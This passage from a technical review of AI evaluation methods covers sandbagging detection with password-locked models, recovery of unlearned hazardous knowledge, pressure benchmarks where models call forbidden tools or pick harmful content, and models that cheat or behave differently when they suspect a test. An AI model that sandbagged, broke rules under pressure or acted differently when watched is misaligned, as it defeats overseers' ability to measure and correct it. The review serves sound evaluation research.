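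Prompting was a poor way to detect sandbagging because many prompts, including irrelevant ones, raised the scores of honest models as much as those of the sandbagging models. The second team classified only one of the five models correctly, and put the probability that a model called Yew was sandbagging at 95%. Yew was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so it had no hidden ability.

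After the contest, the researchers added random noise to the models' weights to try to break the lock. A model's best score with noise averaged 9% above its normal score on tasks where it was sandbagging, and 4% above on tasks where it was performing well. The difference was too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagging model reliably.

Fine-tuning on one demonstration fully restored the hidden ability of both sandbagging models, but the team ran out of time during the contest to try it on Oak's hacking tasks. Oak's success on those tasks rose by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by 13. The share recovered was about 270%, and at least 22 of the 35 points came from something other than removing the lock.

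Honest models improved too. One gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. Most models became almost perfect at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the demonstrated moves. Taylor and colleagues also kept whichever stage of training gave the highest score on the evaluation, which biases the gains upward, as reporting the best of several scaffolds does.

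When further training improves a model's performance, a developer needs to know the source of the gain to tell whether the model was hiding something. The source doesn't matter for estimating how much harm the model could do, because an attacker would benefit from the whole gain. Taylor and colleagues concluded that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommended training on the evaluation task itself. A demonstration from the science questions raised Cedar's success at hacking by 17 points, but training on other tasks did not raise Oak's. Evaluators may therefore need demonstrations of the hazardous task itself.

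According to Taylor and colleagues, *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) also found that fine-tuning on a few samples worked on password-locked models. Training a model to comply with harmful requests restored hidden abilities in that study but not in the contest. Earlier studies often trained on requests much closer to the evaluation, which probably explains the difference.

### How much training brings removed knowledge back

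Developers have two main ways to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model. They can filter the relevant text out of the training data, or they can train the finished model to suppress the knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. In both cases, the natural threshold is the amount of further training after which the knowledge returns.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data that included text related to biological threats and others on data with that text filtered out. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of such text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning throughout, whereas researchers had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. Training stopped at 10,000 steps, so that figure is only a lower limit for this method, and a better method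 might need fewer.

The test of knowledge was WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions that serve as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. Its guess rate is much higher than 25%, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models scored 34% to 35%. Filtering therefore lowered scores by only about 9 percentage points, which leaves little room to measure a gradual recovery. In a harder format, where the model never saw the options together, the filtered models scored near chance.

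Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured a threshold in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They removed knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, then counted how many tokens of biology text it needed in further training to predict such text as well as an ordinary model.

| Method of removal | Tokens until recovery |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
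| Filtering out medicine, chemistry and environmental science too | 92 million |
| Confining biology to certain parameters during training, then deleting them | 92 million |

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a similar gap when they removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their models were ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a model that had undergone unlearning. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size, but the largest model was tiny by current standards.

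Training steps are a poor unit for such comparisons because the number of examples per step varies. According to O'Brien and colleagues' survey of earlier attacks, Łucki and colleagues used up to 3,000 steps with one example each, while Tamirisa and colleagues used up to 500 steps with up to 128 examples each. The second attack could include about 20 times as many examples in a sixth of the steps. Counting tokens is better, but it leaves out the cost of obtaining the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps take little computation and that finding suitable data may be an attacker's main obstacle. The WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce.

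A threshold in training tokens also doesn't measure how well a model resists an attacker who gives it a textbook in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions about hazardous biology when the prompt contained the relevant passage. Circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen subjects, prevented this. However, no safeguard they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a helpful passage.

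### Recovering knowledge or learning it again

Training on 92 million tokens of biology text can teach biology to a model that had no prior knowledge of it, so recovery alone doesn't show that the knowledge was still there. The type of training doesn't show whether a capability is new, either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good demonstrations can give a model new behaviors and that reinforcement learning may only amplify existing ones.

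The solution is to give the same training to a control model that never had the ability. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, the control is the strictly filtered model. The unlearned model recovered in a seventh of the tokens the control needed, so it had probably kept much of its knowledge of biology. The model with deleted parameters took as long as the control, as expected if the deletion had removed the knowledge. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) makes the same comparison and calls its filtered model the "gold standard."

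| Model under test | Control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers quickly | Recovers slowly or not at all | The ability was hidden |
| Recovers | Recovers equally fast | The training taught it |
| Doesn't recover | Doesn't recover | The ability is absent, or the training can't reach it |

The last case is the least informative. Evaluators can learn more from it by giving a password-locked model the same training. If the training restores the locked ability, its failure to produce that ability in the model under test is better evidence that the ability is absent.

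Some measures of recovery omit the control, a model that never had the knowledge. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) defines the recovery rate as the accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining, divided by the accuracy of the original model after the same retraining. Retraining brought accuracy close to its original level on three sets of questions, including one on hazardous knowledge, and the paper concludes that unlearning had hidden most of the information. But if the original model scores 70% after retraining and the unlearned one 60%, the recovery rate is 86% whatever the control would score. If the control also reaches 60% after retraining, the result isn't evidence of hidden knowledge. If the control reaches only 30%, the unlearned model has closed three quarters of the gap between the control and the original. The recovery rate is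 therefore safe to interpret only when retraining can't teach the tested facts, which requires testing on facts that are neither included in the retraining data nor implied by it.

Training on unrelated text is an even cleaner test, because it can't teach the missing subject. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which harmless training tends to bring back what a model has unlearned, but ideally not what it never learned. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers an explanation. In its experiments, which tracked individual weights, fine-tuning on unrelated material mostly moved the weights back along the path they had taken during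 erasure.

A model may also score higher because training has made it more familiar with the test format. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 36 million tokens of multiple-choice questions, from which they had removed material related to hazardous biology. Both gained about 2 points, so unfamiliarity with the format did not explain the filtered model's lower score.

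*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes measuring in bits how much a model learns, since both elicitation and teaching can raise accuracy from the same starting point. The method adds up the model's loss on each training example when it is first seen, then subtracts the finished model's total loss on the same examples. Suppose the finished model's loss is 1 bit per example. If the loss during training was 5 bits on each of the first five examples and 1 bit on each of the rest, the model learned only 20 bits, which suggests that training mainly elicited an ability it already had. If the loss fell steadily from 5 bits to 1 over a thousand examples, the model learned about 2,000 bits. The measure needs no control model, but evaluators would still have to decide how many bits are too many to count as elicitation.

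*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) objects to all such experiments because fine-tuning effectively produces a new model instead of probing the old one. The objection matters if users can reach the model only through a developer's website, where they can't change its weights. The objection is weak for a model that anyone can download, since an attacker could fine-tune it too.

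Good controls are hard to obtain. Filters miss some text, and models can learn from the little that remains. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from short passages in English documents. A filtered model may therefore know some of what it was meant not to learn, which would make hidden knowledge in the model under test harder to detect. Cost is a larger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues budgeted $476,000 for pretraining runs on models far smaller than the leading ones, and a developer is unlikely to train a second frontier model just as a control. An older or smaller model is a cheaper substitute, but it may learn more slowly from the same data, so a difference in recovery speed could reflect general ability instead of hidden knowledge.

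### Whether locked models resemble natural ones

A password-locked model follows a simple rule that its makers trained into it. Greenblatt and colleagues list several reasons why a naturally hidden ability might be harder to bring out. The conditions that reveal it may be more complicated than a password, and the model may never show it by chance, which would leave reinforcement learning with nothing to reward. They also trained their models to excel at the task before locking them, which may have made the good answers unusually easy to bring out.

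One of their experiments suggests that the timing of the lock matters. They trained models with only 18 million parameters on an artificial task of applying a series of functions to numbers. Some models learned the task first and the lock afterward, while others learned both together from the start. Those that learned both together needed two to four times as much data to unlock. The difference is modest, and they all eventually unlocked, but larger models might behave differently.

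A model that sandbags for reasons of its own could also change its behavior in response to the elicitation. Taylor and colleagues warn that it might perform well whenever it recognizes training and underperform elsewhere. Under reinforcement learning, it might fail so consistently that the training never finds a good answer to reinforce. The finding that one demonstration is enough therefore does not establish a standard dose. A frontier model that shows no hazardous ability after a handful of demonstrations could still have one that is more deeply hidden.

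Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, built a harder test with a model that reports software flaws a weaker reviewer would find anyway and withholds those the reviewer would probably miss. The model resisted repeated prompting and, to some extent, further training, which readily unlocked a password-locked model in the same tests.

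No password is available to show that the model still has the ability, so Finke and colleagues check its private written reasoning, which often includes the flaw that the answer leaves out. Without this evidence, they could not tell a stronger lock from a model damaged by their training. Even with it, a method that works on such a model may not work on others, just as an odor assessor's results with n-butanol are a poor guide to their results with other gases. Evaluators should test a method on several models that hide different abilities in different ways before they trust it to show that an ability is absent.

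## Experiments that vary pressure, and estimates of rare misbehavior

A model that can break into a database may do so only when the approved method keeps failing and a manager is demanding results. To study propensity, evaluators keep the model and its tools fixed and change the circumstances, using the strength of the pressure as the level.

### Twelve rising levels

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed pressure scale. It contains 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which includes an AI system copying itself or taking control of others. Each scenario gives the model a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would cause. Because the tools are simulated, the test measures whether a model would choose the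 harmful one, even if it lacks the skill to do such harm unaided.

Every valid call to the safe tool returns an error, and the model learns that the server is at fault. The model can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool.

At level 0, the model receives only the task. If it gives up, or spends 12 turns without calling the forbidden tool, it receives a pressure message at level 1, then one at level 2, and so on up to level 12. Each series uses one of six kinds of pressure, and each message combines five ingredients of that kind. The table shows one ingredient for each kind.

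| Kind of pressure | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Deadline over six months away | Deadline within the hour |
| Financial | 1–5% of revenue lost | Over 95% of revenue lost |
| Resources | Over 95% of processing power left | Under 1% left |
| Self-preservation | 1–10% risk that the model is replaced | 85–99% risk |
| Power | Influence over under 5% of the organization | Influence over 99.9% |
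| Weak oversight | Humans review most actions | Humans review almost none |

The sender also becomes more important, from an automated notification to a senior executive or board member. Each scenario has six series, for a total of 5,874 tests. A test ends at the first call to the forbidden tool or after level 12. The whole conversation stays in the model's context.

Sehwag and colleagues ran the benchmark three times on 12 models. Newer releases have since replaced all 12. The last column below is a rough calculation from their breakdown of each model's failures by level.

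| Model | Failed at level 0 | Failed by level 12 | Level by which half had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | Not reached |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | Not reached |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | Not reached |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | Not reached |
| o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | Not reached |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | Not reached |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 2 |
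| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 1 |

A test without pressure would have ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash alongside Claude Sonnet 4. Asking the models about the rules would have been even less informative, because on average they identified the forbidden tool as off limits in more than 99% of scenarios.

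The name of the forbidden tool mattered more than pressure for some models. When Sehwag and colleagues replaced an alarming name with a bland one and left the warnings in place, o4-mini's final rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. Increasing the pressure through all twelve levels had raised it by only 8 points. A pressure threshold therefore applies only to the scenario wording used to measure it.

Sehwag and colleagues also report a "resilience" score, the average level at which a model failed. This score does not estimate a threshold, because it leaves out every test the model passed. Claude Sonnet 4 failed 12% of the tests and Gemini 2.0 Flash failed 78%, yet Claude has the lower score (1.8 against 2.3), which makes it look less resilient. Statisticians call the results of passed tests censored, because we know only that the failure point, if there is one, lies above level 12. A median over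 all the tests includes these results, and it is above 12 for Claude and about 2 for Gemini.

### What a rising series mixes together

PropensityBench presents weak pressure before strong, as odor laboratories present weak samples before strong ones. An assessor's nose can recover between samples, but a model at level 8 still has the seven earlier messages in its context, along with its own failed calls to the safe tool. The level therefore combines the strength of the latest message, the rank of its sender, the number of messages and failures so far, and the length of the conversation.

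Repetition alone could produce rates as high as these. Suppose pressure had no effect, and a model had an independent 5% chance of using the forbidden tool at each level. Over 13 levels, including level 0, it would use the tool in 1 − 0.95^13, or 49%, of tests. The average final rate across the 12 models was 46.9%. The cumulative curve also can't fall, because the test stops at the first failure.

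The share of surviving tests that end at each level is more informative. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the breakdown implies that this share is about 28% at level 1, 29% at level 2 and 26% at level 3, but only 6% at level 6 and 2% at level 8. The strongest messages seem to have had the least effect. Perhaps the scenarios most likely to lead to misbehavior had already ended. A model that has declined several times may also tend to stay consistent with its earlier replies. The results can't separate these explanations.

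Some evidence suggests that the messages themselves matter, since more than 90% of GPT-4o's forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message. However, GPT-4o gave up on the task at about half of all levels, and the next message was sent as soon as it gave up, so many of its chances to act came right after a message. A control series with 12 neutral messages, such as "please continue," would show how much of the effect is due to pressure.

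To isolate the effect of a message's strength, an evaluator could start a new conversation for every run and choose the pressure level at random. The model would receive the task, a fixed number of errors from the safe tool and a single pressure message. To isolate the effect of accumulation, the evaluator would keep the last message at a fixed level, such as 6, and vary whether the model had already seen no errors or ten, and whether the earlier messages applied pressure or were neutral. Every run should use a history written in advance. If the evaluator used only conversations that had reached level 6 naturally, the sample would leave out the cases in which the model misbehaves most readily.

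Fresh conversations need not take many more turns. Thirteen separate runs of up to 12 turns each use at most 156 turns, the same as one full series, though a series often ends early. The rising series is still useful for measuring how long a model holds out under escalating demands, which real agents may face. Evaluators should describe it that way, since a model that fails at level 7 of a series might ignore the same message in a new conversation.

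*Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) used a practical alternative. Models acting for an auditor first estimated a figure, such as a company's reserve, from its documents. Wang saved each conversation and continued a separate copy with each of 15 follow-up messages, so no message could influence the response to another. All 15 copies also started from the same first answer, which removes much of the noise when comparing them.

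### Nudges, and the information they carry

A nudge is a milder form of pressure that adds an opinion without an argument. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested nine models with nudges in weak, medium and strong wording. The nudges cited either experts or the majority. Half pointed toward the answer that the benchmark counts as correct, and half away from it. Crossing these conditions with factual and moral questions and three styles of prompt gave 972,000 responses, an average of 1,500 per model for each combination.

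The main results use the strong wording. On factual questions, models abandoned a correct answer in 31.8% of cases when the nudge was misleading and corrected a wrong answer in 40.2% of cases when it was helpful. On moral questions, the rates were 37.1% and 36.8%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can partly distinguish helpful nudges from misleading ones on factual questions but not on moral questions.

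The moral result has a simpler explanation. Before any nudge, the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, about what guessing between two options would achieve. If a model's answers are unrelated to the official ones, helpful and misleading nudges should work at equal rates, because both simply push the model to switch. Among answers the models gave with high confidence, Kim and Flanigan found that misleading nudges still worked more often on moral questions (41.2%) than on factual ones (19.3%). This is good evidence that the moral answers were easier to change, but it doesn't show that the models had a correct moral view and failed to use it.

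Three levels of pressure are enough to check whether the response rises with pressure, but not to fit a reliable curve. Stronger wording may also change something besides the pressure. For example, "leading experts agree" applies more pressure than "some people think," but it is also better evidence, so a sensible reader would give it more weight.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, distinguished yielding to pressure from updating on evidence by using puzzles in which the evidence has stated odds, so the correct probability is known exactly. When a user pressed for the other answer without offering evidence, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B switched in 77% of cases. When the prompt stated how reliable the user was, the model switched in 60% of cases for a reliable expert and 54% for a user no better than chance, so it largely ignored the user's reliability, which should have determined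 whether it switched. An evaluator who varies the strength of a nudge should likewise state the speaker's reliability and keep it constant.

Models also change their answers without pressure. Wang measured this with a follow-up that only asked the model to confirm or revise its estimate. The study's six commercial models raised their estimates in 3.7% of these trials, which is the guess rate for yielding to a request for a higher figure.

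### Two levels of economic pressure

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) compared just two levels of pressure. Ten models played investors who read about a news event, picked a meme and chose an online community to post it in. Popular posts earned points. Some of the memes were harmful, with slurs, mockery of disability or invented claims about public figures, and the prompt included a warning that moderators might remove them. In the high-pressure version, a model had to reach a financial target to stay in the game.

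All ten models picked harmful memes more often under high pressure, by an average of 14.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.4 to 19.3). GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39% to 61%, and Mistral Small's from 31% to 38%. If pressure had no effect, all ten models would shift in the same direction in about one in 500 experiments.

The rate was already higher in the first round and showed no clear trend afterward, so the effect of constant pressure did not seem to grow over time. This result may not apply to PropensityBench, where the demands escalate and the safe tool keeps failing.

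Sakib and colleagues interpret the result as models trading ethics for survival. But in one of their own checks, three of the models advised a client instead of investing for themselves, and they recommended harmful memes 9.1 percentage points more often on average. The behavior evidently doesn't require a threat to the model itself. The models may simply have expected provocative memes to earn more points, and given more weight to points when more depended on them.

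Pressure also changed what the models wrote in their reasoning. Under low pressure, GPT-5.1 mentioned a risk or harm every time it chose a harmful meme. Under high pressure, it did so in only 43% of such cases. An evaluator who counted only the harmful choices where the reasoning mentioned a risk or harm would have found that misbehavior fell from 39% of choices to about 26%, even though harmful choices rose.

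An experiment that tests only two levels of pressure can't show where between them the behavior becomes common. Its rate could change gradually or all at once, and could even peak between the two levels.

### When stronger incentives make models more careful

Personal gain, an obvious choice for a pressure scale because it tempts people, can have the opposite effect on models. In *GAIN*, Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami (2026) wrote 200 workplace dilemmas in which a company rule conflicts with a business goal. For example, a company bans custom features, but a large customer threatens to leave without one. Each dilemma had a plain version and five versions with different kinds of pressure. Models and human crowdworkers could follow the rule, break it or refer the matter to a superior.

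People broke the rule in 10.9% of cases without pressure and in 20.1% when breaking it would earn them a bonus or promotion. Gemma 3 and Qwen-3 broke it in roughly 68% to 76% of cases without pressure, but less often when they stood to gain. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss broke it in only 0.6% to 4.0% of cases with the personal incentive. GPT-5 rarely broke rules without pressure either, so its low rate is weaker evidence of a drop. Kawarada and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages self-serving behavior. GPT-4.1's explanations fit this, as they mention the incentive and then cite the risk to the organization.

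The five pressures in GAIN differ in kind, not amount, so the results don't form a curve of behavior against pressure. They do show that a scale of increasing pressure for people can have the opposite effect on a model. A bonus gives a person a reason to break the rule, but to a model it may mainly signal a conflict of interest.

Wang found the same reversal in nine models that were current in late 2026. A partner at the audit firm or the client's finance chief disputed the model's estimate without offering new evidence. They also added either a hint of a job or promotion for the auditor or an irrelevant sentence about a meeting or an office move. The models gave way in 194 of 1,484 trials with the irrelevant sentence and in 52 of 1,484 with the career hint. When the client gave the hint, the models referred the matter to a senior colleague in 611 of 742 trials, compared with 40 when the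 client added the irrelevant sentence.

The irrelevant sentence was an essential control. The open model Qwen3.8 27B gave way to the partner in 91% of trials when the message had no extra sentence, 42% when it included a remark about a meeting room, and 1% when it included the career hint instead. Without the control, the whole fall of 90 points would have looked like an effect of the incentive, although adding an irrelevant sentence accounted for more than half of it.

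Models also reacted to the same incentive in different ways. When the partner hinted at promotion, GPT-6 models referred the matter upward in 72% of trials, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. An evaluator who recorded only whether the model gave in would miss this difference, so it helps to record each possible response separately and plot a curve for each.

Such reversals can cause problems for other designs as well as staircases. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs with no pressure, 30% with moderate pressure and 3% with extreme pressure. A test of only the two extremes would find little misbehavior. A rising series that stops at the first failure would show the increase but miss the later decrease. Evaluators who test fixed levels across the whole range should report the highest rate they find and where it occurs. A single threshold would not describe this curve,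 because the curve crosses any rate between 3% and 30% twice.

### When strong pressure looks like a test

Extreme pressure is also unusual. Few real employees receive a dozen increasingly urgent messages while the only permitted tool is broken and a forbidden one is available. A model may recognize such a scenario as an evaluation and behave better than it otherwise would, and stronger pressure may make the evaluation easier to recognize.

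Suppose that a model misbehaves more often as pressure increases when it believes the situation is real, but misbehaves in only 2% of runs when it suspects a test.

| Level | Rate when unsuspecting | Share of runs with suspicion | Rate the evaluator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 50% | 70% | 16.4% |
| 4 | 80% | 95% | 5.9% |

In real use, the model would reach 50% at level 3. The evaluator sees a rate that never exceeds 17% and falls at the highest level, so they may conclude that the model resists strong pressure.

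Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, write that models often openly recognize an evaluation, speculate about its purpose and occasionally change their behavior in response. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting differently. But if a model raised this possibility in nearly every run, too few runs would remain without it for a useful comparison.

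Telling models about the test has produced mixed results in experiments. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) began the prompt for a task that tempts models to cheat with a line stating that the environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work covers one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

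In their own experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. The correct purpose and an incorrect one moved the rate substantially in opposite directions. This may explain part of peralice's result, since that line also revealed what the benchmark measured.

Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen examined six models on long agent tasks that include a warning, restriction or obstacle, and compared the results with similar decisions in production. All six behaved worse in the evaluations, and the gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might bypass a restriction that it would follow in production. Evaluators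 therefore can't assume that a test result is a lower bound on misbehavior.

In a pressure experiment, the model may infer a different purpose at different levels of pressure. A mild reminder about a deadline looks like ordinary work, while a message from the board about imminent bankruptcy may look like a test of ethics. An evaluator can check for this by counting how often the model's reasoning mentions a test at each level and recording what purpose it gives. If these mentions become more frequent as the pressure rises, the fitted threshold is unreliable. The evaluator can also state the purpose of the test in half the runs at every level. If this makes a large difference at level 2 and none at level 10, the model had probably already inferred the purpose at level 10.

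Counting mentions works only if the model writes down its suspicions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-release tests indicate a weakening of several properties that make AI systems monitorable, so a lack of remarks about being tested is becoming weaker evidence that a model took the scenario for real. Evaluators can address this problem directly by making the scenarios more realistic. They can use moderate pressure taken from real workplaces and let the safe tool succeed in some runs, so that its failure does not by itself reveal the test.

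### Forecasting failures from a small sample

Some behaviors are too rare to appear in any practical number of test runs. Even if 3,000 runs show no misbehavior, the true rate could still be one in a thousand, which would mean a million incidents in a billion uses. Raising the pressure and extrapolating back to low pressure is risky, because curves that are close together where a behavior is common can differ by a large factor where it is rare. Three other methods are meant to estimate small probabilities more directly.

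Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that some queries are far more likely than others to produce a dangerous behavior. They call this likelihood the query's elicitation probability. A query with a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behavior will look harmless if an evaluator runs it once. But if the evaluator can measure that small probability, they can learn something about what more dangerous queries might do.

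An evaluator can calculate the probability of a specific output, such as a particular set of instructions, without generating it, by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each successive token. For a broader behavior, the evaluator has to run each query many times and count how often the behavior occurs.

The forecast then extends the pattern among the most dangerous queries in the test. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

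*s* = −ln(−ln *p*),

and draw on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. It suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above *s* should fall along a straight line. Each time the share becomes ten times smaller, the score then rises by the same amount. This is equivalent to multiplying the exponent of *p* by a constant fraction.

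For example, suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold drop in frequency, the forecast is as follows.

| How rare the query is | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
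| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Running a thousand of these queries once each would almost certainly not produce the behavior. Among queries from a million users, the most dangerous one would produce it about one in every 15 times somebody sent that query.

Jones and colleagues validated the method by forecasting from a small set of queries and then measuring a much larger one. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a serious problem, but not to show that a model falls just below a policy threshold.

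The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. Attackers searching for weaknesses break this assumption, as does a new product that brings in a different kind of user. The method also assumes that the straight line continues beyond the range tested. If one query in ten million contains a trigger unlike anything in the sample, the sample will not reveal it.

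### Making the rare behavior common, then correcting for it

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) studied a narrower problem with a known answer. They estimated how often a small language model's most likely next token would be a particular rare one, given randomly generated inputs. The true probabilities ranged from about one in a billion to one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured them by running more than four billion inputs, but let each estimation method run the model only about 65,000 times.

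They compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation. Importance sampling, which Højmark and colleagues applied to expert best-of-N, here means searching for inputs that make the rare token more likely and reweighting the results. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare token. Both did better than counting occurrences, and importance sampling did best.

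Although activation extrapolation is less accurate, it doesn't need to find any input that causes the failure. That would matter if a model misbehaved only in response to a secret trigger that no search could discover. But the method depends on the assumed shape of the distribution far from the data. The experiments also used models with only a few layers and a failure defined by one token, so they provide little evidence about whether either approach would work for deception by a frontier model.

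Angell and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to whole responses. They created unsafe versions of the model under test, which give harmful responses more often, and drew responses from these. Each harmful response then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

estimated rate = average of (1 if harmful, otherwise 0) × (probability under the original model)/(probability under the unsafe model).

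Suppose that 100 of 500 responses from the unsafe version are harmful, and that the original model was on average 2,000 times less likely to write them. The original model's estimated rate of harmful responses is then 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original model directly would take about 10,000 runs to produce one harmful response. Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

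The formula is accurate only if the unsafe version can produce every kind of harmful response that the original can. If the original model's rare failures are subtle lies and the unsafe version tells only blatant ones, the sample will contain no subtle lies and the estimate will be too low. Long responses are also difficult, because the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. Over thousands of tokens that product can vary enormously, and one or two responses may determine the entire estimate. Agent tasks that run for hours are therefore much harder to evaluate this way than single replies. The method also needs the probabilities from both models, so an outside evaluator who can see only the text can't use it.

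These methods estimate how often a model fails on a given query or mix of queries. To estimate the deployment rate from these results, or from pressure experiments, an evaluator also needs to know how often each circumstance arises. Suppose a model misbehaves in one in a million ordinary conversations and in half of conversations under extreme pressure, and that one conversation in 100,000 involves such pressure. In a million conversations, the ordinary ones would produce about one incident and the ten under extreme pressure would produce about five. The deployment rate would then depend mostly on how common extreme pressure is, which developers can estimate only from records of real use.

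## Calibrating the judges

Judges matter most when a behavior is rare, because their false alarms can then outnumber the real cases. A real case is an output that shows the behavior, such as a working exploit or a deceptive reply. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of all other outputs that it leaves unflagged. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% misses 10% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of other outputs.

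### How judge errors change the curve

Suppose that the behavior truly occurs with probability *p*(*x*) at level *x*. If the judge's error rates are the same at every level, the evaluator records the behavior at a rate of

(1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × *p*(*x*).

False alarms therefore raise the lower end of the curve, like a guess rate, and misses lower its top, like a lapse rate. With the judge above, the recorded curve runs from 5% to 90%. If the true curve is logistic with a threshold of 0.5 and a slope of 10, the recorded rate reaches 50% at a level of 0.51, so the usual threshold hardly moves. But the level at which the recorded rate reaches 10% falls from 0.28 to 0.22, which makes the model look more capable than it is.

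Judging errors distort the shape of the curve when their rate varies with the level. Suppose a judge's specificity is 99% when the model gets no hint and falls steadily to 80% when it gets most of the solution, because failed attempts then look more polished. The recorded success rate of a model that never succeeds would rise from 1% to 20%, so hints would appear to help the model when they don't.

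A similar problem arises in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its refusals. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined an attack that draws up to 10,000 responses to slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the one a judge considers most harmful. Each extra response gives the judge another chance to make a mistake, as repeated answers do in a long run. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate of those tested, but the lowest after correcting for the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. Length may also affect judges, since *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes that longer records of a model's work make model reviewers more inclined to reject the work, even when it is correct. If so, a larger token budget could change the judge's error rates as well as the model's success.

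Evaluators can look for this problem by having experts label a sample of outputs at several levels. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI Security Institute, presents a suitable regression method and demonstrates it on simulated data. The regression predicts each score from the grader, the model under test and combinations of the two, and gives the uncertainty of each effect. In a threshold design, the evaluator would add the level as a predictor and check whether the gap between judge and experts changes from level to level.

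### Telling cases apart and being ready to flag them

A judge can make many false alarms because it can't tell real cases from others, or because it flags anything slightly suspicious. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two causes. It assumes that each output gives the judge some amount of evidence, and that real cases give more on average than other outputs, though the two ranges overlap. The judge flags every output whose evidence is above a cutoff, called the *criterion*. *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds* (2013) explains that the theory has no distinct states of detecting and not detecting, unlike ISO 13301's model of guessing.

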